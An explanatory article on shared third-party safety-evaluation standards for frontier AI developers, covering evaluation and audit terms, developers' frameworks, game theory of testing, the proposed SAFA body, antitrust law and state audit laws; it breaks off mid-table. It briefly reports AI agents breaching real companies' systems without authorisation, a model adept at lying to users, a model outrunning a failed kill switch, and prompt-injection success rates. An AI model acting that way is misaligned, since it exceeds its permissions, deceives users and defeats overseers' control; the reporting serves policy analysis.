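# Shared third-party safety-evaluation standards for frontier AI developers

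## What a shared safety-evaluation standard is

A shared safety-evaluation standard is a common set of rules for testing the most capable AI models and checking what their developers claim about them. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the limit of current capability. They already test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. But each company tests under its own safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards each one requires. The research organisation METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve developers with such a policy. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still took place inside the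 companies in November 2026.

The matter became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out many steps on their own) entered real systems without authorisation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into real companies' systems, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub that such incidents led it to raise its estimate of the risk from unintended model behaviour from very low to low.

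### Evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do despite its safeguards. In a typical evaluation, the capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, as Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). These scores measure how the two models performed under test conditions and don't show whether OpenAI stores the models securely or follows its own release rules.

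An audit examines whether a company's claims are true and its practices meet stated criteria. An auditor may run evaluations but does not have to. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In principle, a company could pass that kind of audit even if its newest model did very badly on every safety test, provided that it had filed the right reports about the results.

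Certification is a formal declaration by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a written standard. It requires a pass mark set in advance, which is the main obstacle for frontier AI. Anthropic writes in the same policy that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Assurance is the broadest of these terms and covers all the ways of giving outsiders justified confidence in a company's claims. It comes in degrees, since a week of reading documents supports less confidence than months of access to the model.

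Checks also differ by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the developer tests its own model. In a second-party check, a customer tests what it is buying, as when a bank tries out a model before its clients use it. In a third-party check, the tester is an organisation that neither made the product nor is buying it. These types can be hard to tell apart because developers often bring outside experts into their own tests. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Even if some of those experts came from outside, this was a first-party finding because OpenAI drew the conclusion.

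### The organisations involved

- Frontier developers: besides the three companies above, METR's list of those with a safety framework includes Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Anthropic gives a newer name for it, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
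- The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing advanced AI and researching its risks.
- METR is a non-profit organisation in California that measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own.
- Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an association of frontier developers that publishes technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice.

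### Six things a standard can fix

Two companies that say they want a common standard may have quite different things in mind. A standard can fix any of the following:

1. What the test covers: which risks, and what level of capability counts as dangerous.
2. How the test runs: the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring, and the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability.
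3. Who runs it.
4. What access the tester gets, from the public product up to a version without safeguards and the company's internal records.
5. What the tester reports, and to whom.
6. What follows from failure, which could be a delayed release, extra safeguards, a fine or nothing at all.

Developers can agree on one of these items without agreeing on the rest, and they can interpret even a single item differently. For example, most people who worry about automated AI research could agree to describe the risk as, roughly, AI systems that speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to keep up, but measuring it is harder. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this risk, which is crossed if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and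 looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if progress normally amounts to a ninefold "effective scaleup" each year, a year at double pace would bring an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic had to settle a case that the earlier wording left open, in which overall progress holds steady only because help from AI offsets a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic decided that this would not count, but another developer could adopt the same threshold in good faith and decide the opposite.

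Developers may also fail to follow a written method, and the method can go out of date. Early versions of Anthropic's policy specified, for example, the share of computing to devote to elicitation (1%) and a sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and the danger threshold. After a year, the company reviewed its own record (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations had finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and counting its best answer. In one domain, the tests did not aim to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and it replaced the specifics with general requirements, partly because it had found that specific methods go out of date. The lapses look minor, but an outsider comparing two companies' published scores could not have seen them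 unless the companies disclosed them, and under-elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

Developers sometimes get a common test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, created one with the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, compared with 83.2% for its predecessor. The 7.1% is an average of rates that ranged from 0.2% on coding tasks to 24.4% on tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. Anthropic's comparison with other developers omits the screen tasks for three models (Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3), so any overall score for them leaves out the kind of task on which Haiku did worst. Anthropic also ran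 its own models without the extra protections it adds in its products. Anthropic discloses these choices, and they may all be sensible, but whoever used the common test was free to make them. Anthropic also does not say what score would count as a pass.

External review can be limited in scope and effect. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a risk report (its regular published account of the dangers of its models) if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the overall risk. A review is also required if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, requests one. Reviewers receive the report almost without redactions, have 30 days to comment in public, and may publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. These reporting terms are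 generous, but reviewers' access is narrow. The policy promises them the report and some answers to follow-up questions, but not use of the model. A damning review would also have no automatic effect, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final determination.

Competition puts the most pressure on the consequences a developer attaches to its evaluations. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer stops while others carry on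 with weaker protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It now commits to delay if it has clear evidence of a significant lead in highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and its own protections fall short of theirs. Whether one finds Anthropic's reasoning convincing or merely convenient, it supports a shared standard, because a delay that applies to every developer puts none of them behind the others.

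### Cyber capability in three frameworks

The differences between the three leading developers' frameworks are easiest to see by comparing how each treats a single risk, such as cyber capability, the risk behind the incidents of 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, now in its second version (April 2025), has a High and a Critical level for cyber. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) explains in plain language that a model is Critical if it can discover unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without a human steering each step. The High level is less clear. The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls its wording vague and objects that it depends on "automating" attack work, when AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it automates anything.

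Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has Critical Capability Levels. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards, and they cover cyber attacks as one kind of misuse. The word "critical" can mislead anyone comparing Google with OpenAI, which uses it for the top of a scale, above a High level that already counts as dangerous.

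Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic notes that the policy does not cover every danger it considers important, and it does test for hacking ability. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's testing and safety, presents cyber evaluations in a separate section from the evaluations under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The same hacking skill would give a model the top rating at OpenAI and might cross a threshold at Google, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it.

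Developers also differ in what triggers a test. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High cyber level. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its process, within a broader assessment that includes an explicit judgement on whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic uses a partly fixed schedule and has no trigger that refers to cyber. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. In between, it publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

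OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each judge their own models. OpenAI alone decided how to classify Astra, which it put at "cannot rule out" on 7 August 2026. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported what the company called preliminary evidence, and on 1 September OpenAI rated the model Critical and paired the rating with stronger safeguards for release. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, an internal governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case (a documented argument that a model is safe enough) before broad release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but the board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

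The divergence comes partly from uncertainty about how to measure these risks and partly from the companies' freedom to rewrite their frameworks at any time. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework too. Legal duties have not yet removed the differences. When OpenAI explained in May 2026 how its practices fit Californian and European rules, it did so in a separate document and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The developers have at least begun to compare their approaches to cyber risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the first report in its series on a specific risk, though the planned industry standards body would have to go further.

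Both OpenAI and Anthropic now argue publicly for common rules. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants standards that supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and baselines for how rigorous safeguards must be. These mostly concern how tests are run and what their results have to show. Anthropic also wants harmonised standards of evidence, but writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough. That would take the final judgement away from developers, who could keep it while accepting all of OpenAI's definitions.

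## How competing developers agree on a standard

When Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, it argued that a developer who stops alone lets whoever has the weakest protections set the pace. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of this problem. The model is crude, but it shows what an agreement between rivals has to change and how strong the agreement must be.

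### Two developers and a penalty

Suppose two companies each have a new model ready and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test it thoroughly or skip most of the testing. The illustrative payoffs below reflect everything a company cares about, including revenue, reputation and the chance of a disaster. Company A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
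| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A skips** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developers A and B both test, both do well. If only A skips testing, A releases weeks earlier and takes B's customers. If both skip it, neither gains a lead and both carry a higher risk of an accident.

If company B tests, company A's payoff is 4 for testing and 5 for skipping. If B skips, A's payoff is 1 for testing and 2 for skipping. A does better by skipping in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both skip and get 2 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless, and both may wish that everyone tested.

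Suppose skipping carries a penalty, *p*. Against a rival that tests, skipping is then worth 5 − *p* and testing is worth 4. Against a rival that skips, skipping is worth 2 − *p* and testing is worth 1. Any penalty above 1 therefore makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies then test and get 4 each, and neither incurs the penalty. This is the basic reason a company might ask for a rule that binds it.

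The penalty has to be larger if cheating is hard to detect. If outsiders notice a skipped test only one time in four, a company will treat the penalty as a quarter of its actual size, so the penalty must exceed 4. It also has to be larger if the race is tighter. Suppose being the only company to skip is worth 7 instead of 5. With a penalty of 2, a company still does better by skipping if its rival tests (5 against 4), but it does better by testing if its rival skips (1 against 0), so the stable result is that one company tests and the other doesn't. Only a penalty above 3 gets both to test.

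Companies also face this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each tests until the other skips, then skips in every later round. Cheating then gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round. If a company values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the future loss is worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 1 when *d* is at least one third. Fairly patient rivals can therefore keep testing without any penalty, provided that each can see what the other does. Frontier developers probably don't meet these conditions. A company that expects its next model to automate AI research may think that the next lead will be decisive, so that later rounds hardly count. Rivals also can't see each other's internal tests, although a standard that requires comparable reports would help with that.

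There are signs of this kind of reciprocity. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access without waiting for anyone else, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that OpenAI made a similar promise. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, went further and proposed that rivals test one another's models before release. He wanted "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to take part, Rubio-Licht reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

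According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a limited version of Musk's idea, a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. A rival has an incentive to look for problems, but it also profits from any finding that delays its competitor. The proposed agreement covers only models already on sale, and by then a company that skipped its tests would have gained most of the benefit of skipping them.

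Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. If he is right, skipping alone is worth less than the 4 shown in the table, because an accident would badly hurt the developer that skipped, and there is no dilemma to solve. Some evidence supports him. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved adept at lying to users in internal tests, although no rule required OpenAI to withhold it. However, Fladgate also reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures that same month. In one, an automated kill switch failed, and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

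The larger problem with Zuckerberg's view is that much of the harm falls on people other than the developer. OpenAI's agents got into government websites in Australia and the United States, and a developer naturally has an incentive to prevent such damage only to the extent that it would lose business, be sued or face regulation.

### What a voluntary body can charge for cheating

An industry body without legal powers can still publish a member's failures, or suspend or expel the member. It can also write fines into its membership contract and sue to collect them. But members can resign, so the largest penalty the body can impose on future conduct is roughly what a company would lose by leaving. That loss is small if membership brings little more than a logo, but it grows if big customers, insurers or governments refuse to deal with companies outside the scheme.

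The UK's voluntary testing arrangement gives some idea of what happens when a developer declines outside evaluation. Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. Anthropic runs its own tests, so this isn't quite the same as skipping evaluation, but the reported consequences were criticism and more pressure on the British government to give the institute legal powers.

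Existing law might help enforce a standard. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* relays the argument that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish companies for breaking public safety commitments. This would work much better with a detailed standard than with a general pledge, because it is hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", whereas a company that says it gave a model ten attempts at each task when it gave two has made a false statement. A company could still escape by withdrawing the promise before breaking it.

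Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued in an interview with Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults before release but can't change what companies do without other tools. These include a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix deficiencies. Rubio-Licht concludes that a lab whose model fails should have to fix it or hold it back. No purely voluntary arrangement has yet required this.

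### The alliances before SAFA

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised technical evaluations, benchmarks and a public library of solutions to support best practices and standards. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum now lists its mandates as best practice and support for standards, research, and information sharing. Its publications include a report on third-party assessment. This work makes testing cheaper and better, but none of the mandates involves ruling on a member's model or penalising the member. In the two-company game, the Forum slightly improves the payoff from testing but leaves *p* at zero.

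The AI Evaluator Forum brings together the organisations that do the testing. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators compete for work, and a developer can choose whichever one asks for the least access and gives it the most control over publication. This becomes harder if the respected evaluators all insist on the same minimum conditions. Evaluators can refuse to work with a developer, but they can't force it to hire an outside evaluator.

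Another venue is the Appia Foundation, at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit best known for hosting open-source software that competing companies build and fund together. Neutral ownership makes such a host attractive because no competitor can rewrite the shared material alone. This settles who keeps the text of a standard, but getting developers to obey it is harder.

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes in some detail. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

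After that last step, a company that refused the test would lose the American market, which is worth far more than a few weeks' lead. Hassabis also wanted a body that could do serious technical work. He wrote that it would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to attract world-class staff and pay for computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

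### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Most public information about it comes from this one report, which relies on unnamed sources.

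As Asianet Newsable relays the plan, SAFA would:

- support outside organisations that test models before deployment
- set guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice
- set qualifications for the auditors who examine models and developers.

These functions cover much of what a standard can specify, including who tests and what they report, but not the consequences of failure. Stan notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that nobody has set out the body's enforcement powers.

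The working group disagrees about whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to add its own evaluations. The argument for this is that testing takes scarce staff and a lot of computing power, and the developers have both. One objection is that a body funded by the developers would both write the tests and grade the results. It would also need early access to every leading company's unreleased models, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that this would make any such body one of the world's most valuable espionage targets.

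The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends separating safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation, each with its own structure and funding. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, and companies would pay for the shared testing equipment. This seems better than either side's position in SAFA's internal dispute, but it depends on someone outside the industry being willing to fund years of specification work.

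The companies appear to want credibility in Washington, judging by the people under discussion. Candidates for chief executive reportedly include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an investor, were on a shortlist for chair. Accounts differ on how far the recruiting had gone. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the original report, says that some people on the list had not yet been formally approached.

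Two possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject very well, but both would have conflicts of interest, because SAFA sets the qualifications for evaluators such as METR and the standards for OpenAI. Few experts in this field lack such ties, so SAFA would need rules about when an adviser has to step aside.

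Membership is also open. The plan names only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. 李 reports that the working group does not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open-source models, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models passed a capability threshold, which SAFA would set.

The companies had first wanted a partnership with the federal government. The White House considered one and drafted an executive order, which stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, while Stan says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true. The White House then told the three companies to find consensus in the industry before it would get involved. This condition gave the companies most opposed to new rules something close to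 a veto, and the industry, which includes Meta and NVIDIA, did not agree.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies committed to internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an outside assessor, and a board committee to receive the findings. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the text contains no penalties, designates no agency to supervise compliance and does not settle what the auditors must test. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, so Meta and NVIDIA are now at least nominally included in those discussions.

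Developers seem to find it much easier to sign principles than to agree on a protocol. By early December 2026 SAFA's launch had not been confirmed, despite reports that it formally began in October, though its original target date was still some weeks away. In October the AI Security Institute offered, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), to help companies develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and said it did not want to mandate requirements. In early December LaCasse reported, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

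### Why FINRA can punish its members

SAFA's founders modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry runs and pays for a body that sets and enforces rules for its own members. FINRA can work as a regulator because of three features Congress gave it, and SAFA as currently planned has none of them.

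FINRA membership is compulsory in practice, because US law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join. FINRA can therefore impose penalties that would drive members out of a voluntary body. It fines and suspends firms, bars individuals from the industry, and in serious cases expels a firm, which usually closes it. A developer expelled from SAFA could continue selling its models.

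The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA, must approve most changes to FINRA's rules. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC, which can cancel or reduce the penalty. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not constitutionally expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If Congress ever gave SAFA the power to keep a model off the market, a government agency would probably need to be able to review each such ruling. CAISI tests models, but it doesn't license developers and has no power like the SEC's.

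FINRA also has a rule against industry control that SAFA could copy without any new law. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. Copying the rule would impose little burden, but a public majority is only a partial protection. The Council on Foreign Relations notes a lingering worry about "composition drift", in which the outside governors' interests shift over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

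The analogy between FINRA and SAFA is weakest on the rules themselves. A FINRA examiner can check whether a broker kept customers' money in a separate account, and everyone agrees what that means. There is no settled science of testing frontier models, and the models change between measurements, so SAFA would not know what score should stop a release even if it had all of FINRA's powers.

### What competition law allows

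Competitors that agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, as competition law is called in the United States. The central rule, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions alone are not a defence.

Amodei wants the government to issue a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, responded that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Fladgate reports that he warned this could look like "moat digging", in which leading companies protect themselves from newcomers. OpenAI believes developers don't need a waiver to work on common standards. They may disagree partly because "coordination" can mean anything from comparing test methods to agreeing to slow down.

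US antitrust law leaves competitors a good deal of room for the milder forms of agreement. Competitors often write standards together, for products ranging from electrical fittings to wireless networks, and courts usually judge the results under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, an organisation that develops voluntary consensus standards can also limit its liability by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC of its work. If it later loses an antitrust case over that work, it pays actual damages instead of the usual triple amount.

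To be protected by the Act, SAFA must have procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, which a group of three developers would struggle to show. Even then, the Act would not protect the companies that take part in SAFA. Those companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to sue over a planned arrangement, but a private plaintiff could still sue.

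Three Supreme Court cases show the antitrust risks when competitors set standards together. In Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961), a gas burner manufacturer alleged that an industry association had denied its seal of approval using tests that were not objective, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner. The court allowed the claim to proceed. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), steel conduit makers had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code, and the court refused them antitrust immunity. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as necessary for public safety. The court held that they could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

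The engineers' case is a problem for anyone who wants developers to agree on a slower pace, because the argument for slowing down is roughly that competition in AI is dangerous. According to the Center for AI Safety, a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. A shared test protocol looks much safer legally if each company decides for itself what to do about the results. An agreed 30-day wait before release falls somewhere between that and an agreement to slow development.

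The two-company game suggests that a standard needs a penalty, but a court would look most closely at an agreement among rivals to penalise one another. A joint refusal to deal with developers who fail the test would be a strong penalty, but it would also closely resemble the conduct challenged in *Radiant Burners*.

Government supervision would also help against antitrust claims. In Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from such claims because the SEC actively supervised them. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the Court ruled against the exchange for ordering members to cut their private wires to outside dealers without a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that order. SAFA's founders dropped federal oversight from the plan, and so lost a source of penalties and a possible antitrust defense.

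The Center for AI Safety suggests that the White House Accord could work as the waiver Amodei asked for, because it provides for regular meetings on standards. The accord may well make federal officials less inclined to sue. But a president's signature on a voluntary document does not exempt companies from the Sherman Act, under which private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can also sue. The Defense Production Act may already offer firmer protection, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for actions under certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements. One condition is that the attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would serve the purpose, so Ferguson's suspicion would matter a great deal.

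### Weak standards and closed doors

Critics mainly complain that standards the leading developers write for themselves will be too weak and that they will keep competitors out.

Critics say a voluntary body will set a weak standard, because if any founder can walk away, the standard can't demand much more than the least willing founder will accept. The three companies already treat cyber capability differently, and the easiest way to reconcile their frameworks would be a rule loose enough to fit all of them. Funding is another concern. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the Council on Foreign Relations calls this the closest analogy to developers who fund their own evaluators. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called self-policing "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles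 Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). According to 李, a person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum remarked more cynically that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation.

The best reply is that companies hold most of the knowledge needed to write these tests, and that legislatures are slow. Robinson himself says that model generations are now only weeks apart, which is too fast for any statute to keep a list of test tasks current. The Accord also allows that its steps may later become law, so a weak private standard might develop into a stronger public one. These are good reasons to let industry experts help write the technical details, but much weaker reasons to let companies decide whether to comply, which was Robinson's main objection.

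Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails but objecting to who writes them. Cohere competes with these labs and so has an interest in making this accusation, but a shared standard can indeed exclude smaller companies. Much of the cost of testing is the same whatever a company's size. A $5 million evaluation costs 0.01% of revenue for a developer that brings in $50 billion, and 10% for one that brings in $50 million. The founders can also write their existing practices into the standard, which makes it cheap for them to meet and expensive for everyone else. Such a standard could hurt their rivals while being too weak to restrain the founders themselves.

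Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also worry about standards that require safeguards the developer controls after release, such as filters on its servers. An open-weight model would fail such a standard however harmless it is. A standard that measured dangerous capability first, and required safeguards only above a threshold, would be fairer to them. An open-weight model above the threshold would still have difficulty passing, and arguably should, because its developer can't recall it.

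SAFA's reported solution is to leave most of these companies out of the first round, which spares them the cost but gives them no say in rules that may later bind them. Leaving them out also weakens the scheme for its members, because a capable rival outside it faces no penalty for skipping tests. The founders therefore have a strong reason to extend the rules to these companies once they have written them. Open membership, published criteria, fees that rise with revenue and a right of appeal would address much of Gomez's complaint. Most of these would also help SAFA qualify under the 2004 Act, so it is a little surprising that the membership rules were still undecided when candidates for chief executive were already in the news.

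A seat on SAFA's board might satisfy Cohere, but better membership rules would not satisfy every outsider. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials are making these choices without political accountability, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, which new membership rules would not provide.

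## How laws make outside evaluation compulsory

Legislators can attach a real penalty to skipping an evaluation because a developer can't opt out of the law the way it can resign from an industry body such as SAFA. They still have to decide what the outside assessor examines, and the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 differ considerably on this.

In a compliance audit, the assessor takes the developer's safety framework as given and checks whether the developer followed it. In a judgement of adequacy, the assessor asks whether following the framework perfectly would keep the risk acceptably low. If a restaurant's rota says to clean the kitchen once a fortnight, a compliance auditor would check that the staff did so, while someone judging adequacy would ask whether once a fortnight is often enough.

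Compliance audits are much easier to write into law than audits of whether a company's safety framework is adequate. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares the company's conduct with its written framework, and two competent auditors should usually reach the same conclusion. Judging adequacy requires deciding how much danger is too much, and experts disagree about that. However, a company that follows a bad framework can still pass a compliance audit.

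### Audits against a developer's own framework

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess its risks, but the law doesn't require an outsider to check compliance or set a schedule for outside audits.

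New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an outside audit of whether the developer follows its framework.

Laws of this kind penalize developers for breaking their own commitments, which gives them a reason to commit to less. Suppose one company's framework requires a full round of cyber tests every month and a rival's requires one every year. If the first company misses a month, it has broken the law, even though it has tested eleven times as often as its rival. Anthropic had other reasons for replacing the specific methods in its policy with general requirements, but a legal penalty for deviations would give every developer a reason to do the same.

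### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require compliance audits and judgements of adequacy. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party. The bill sorts developers into tiers, and developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below.

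| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
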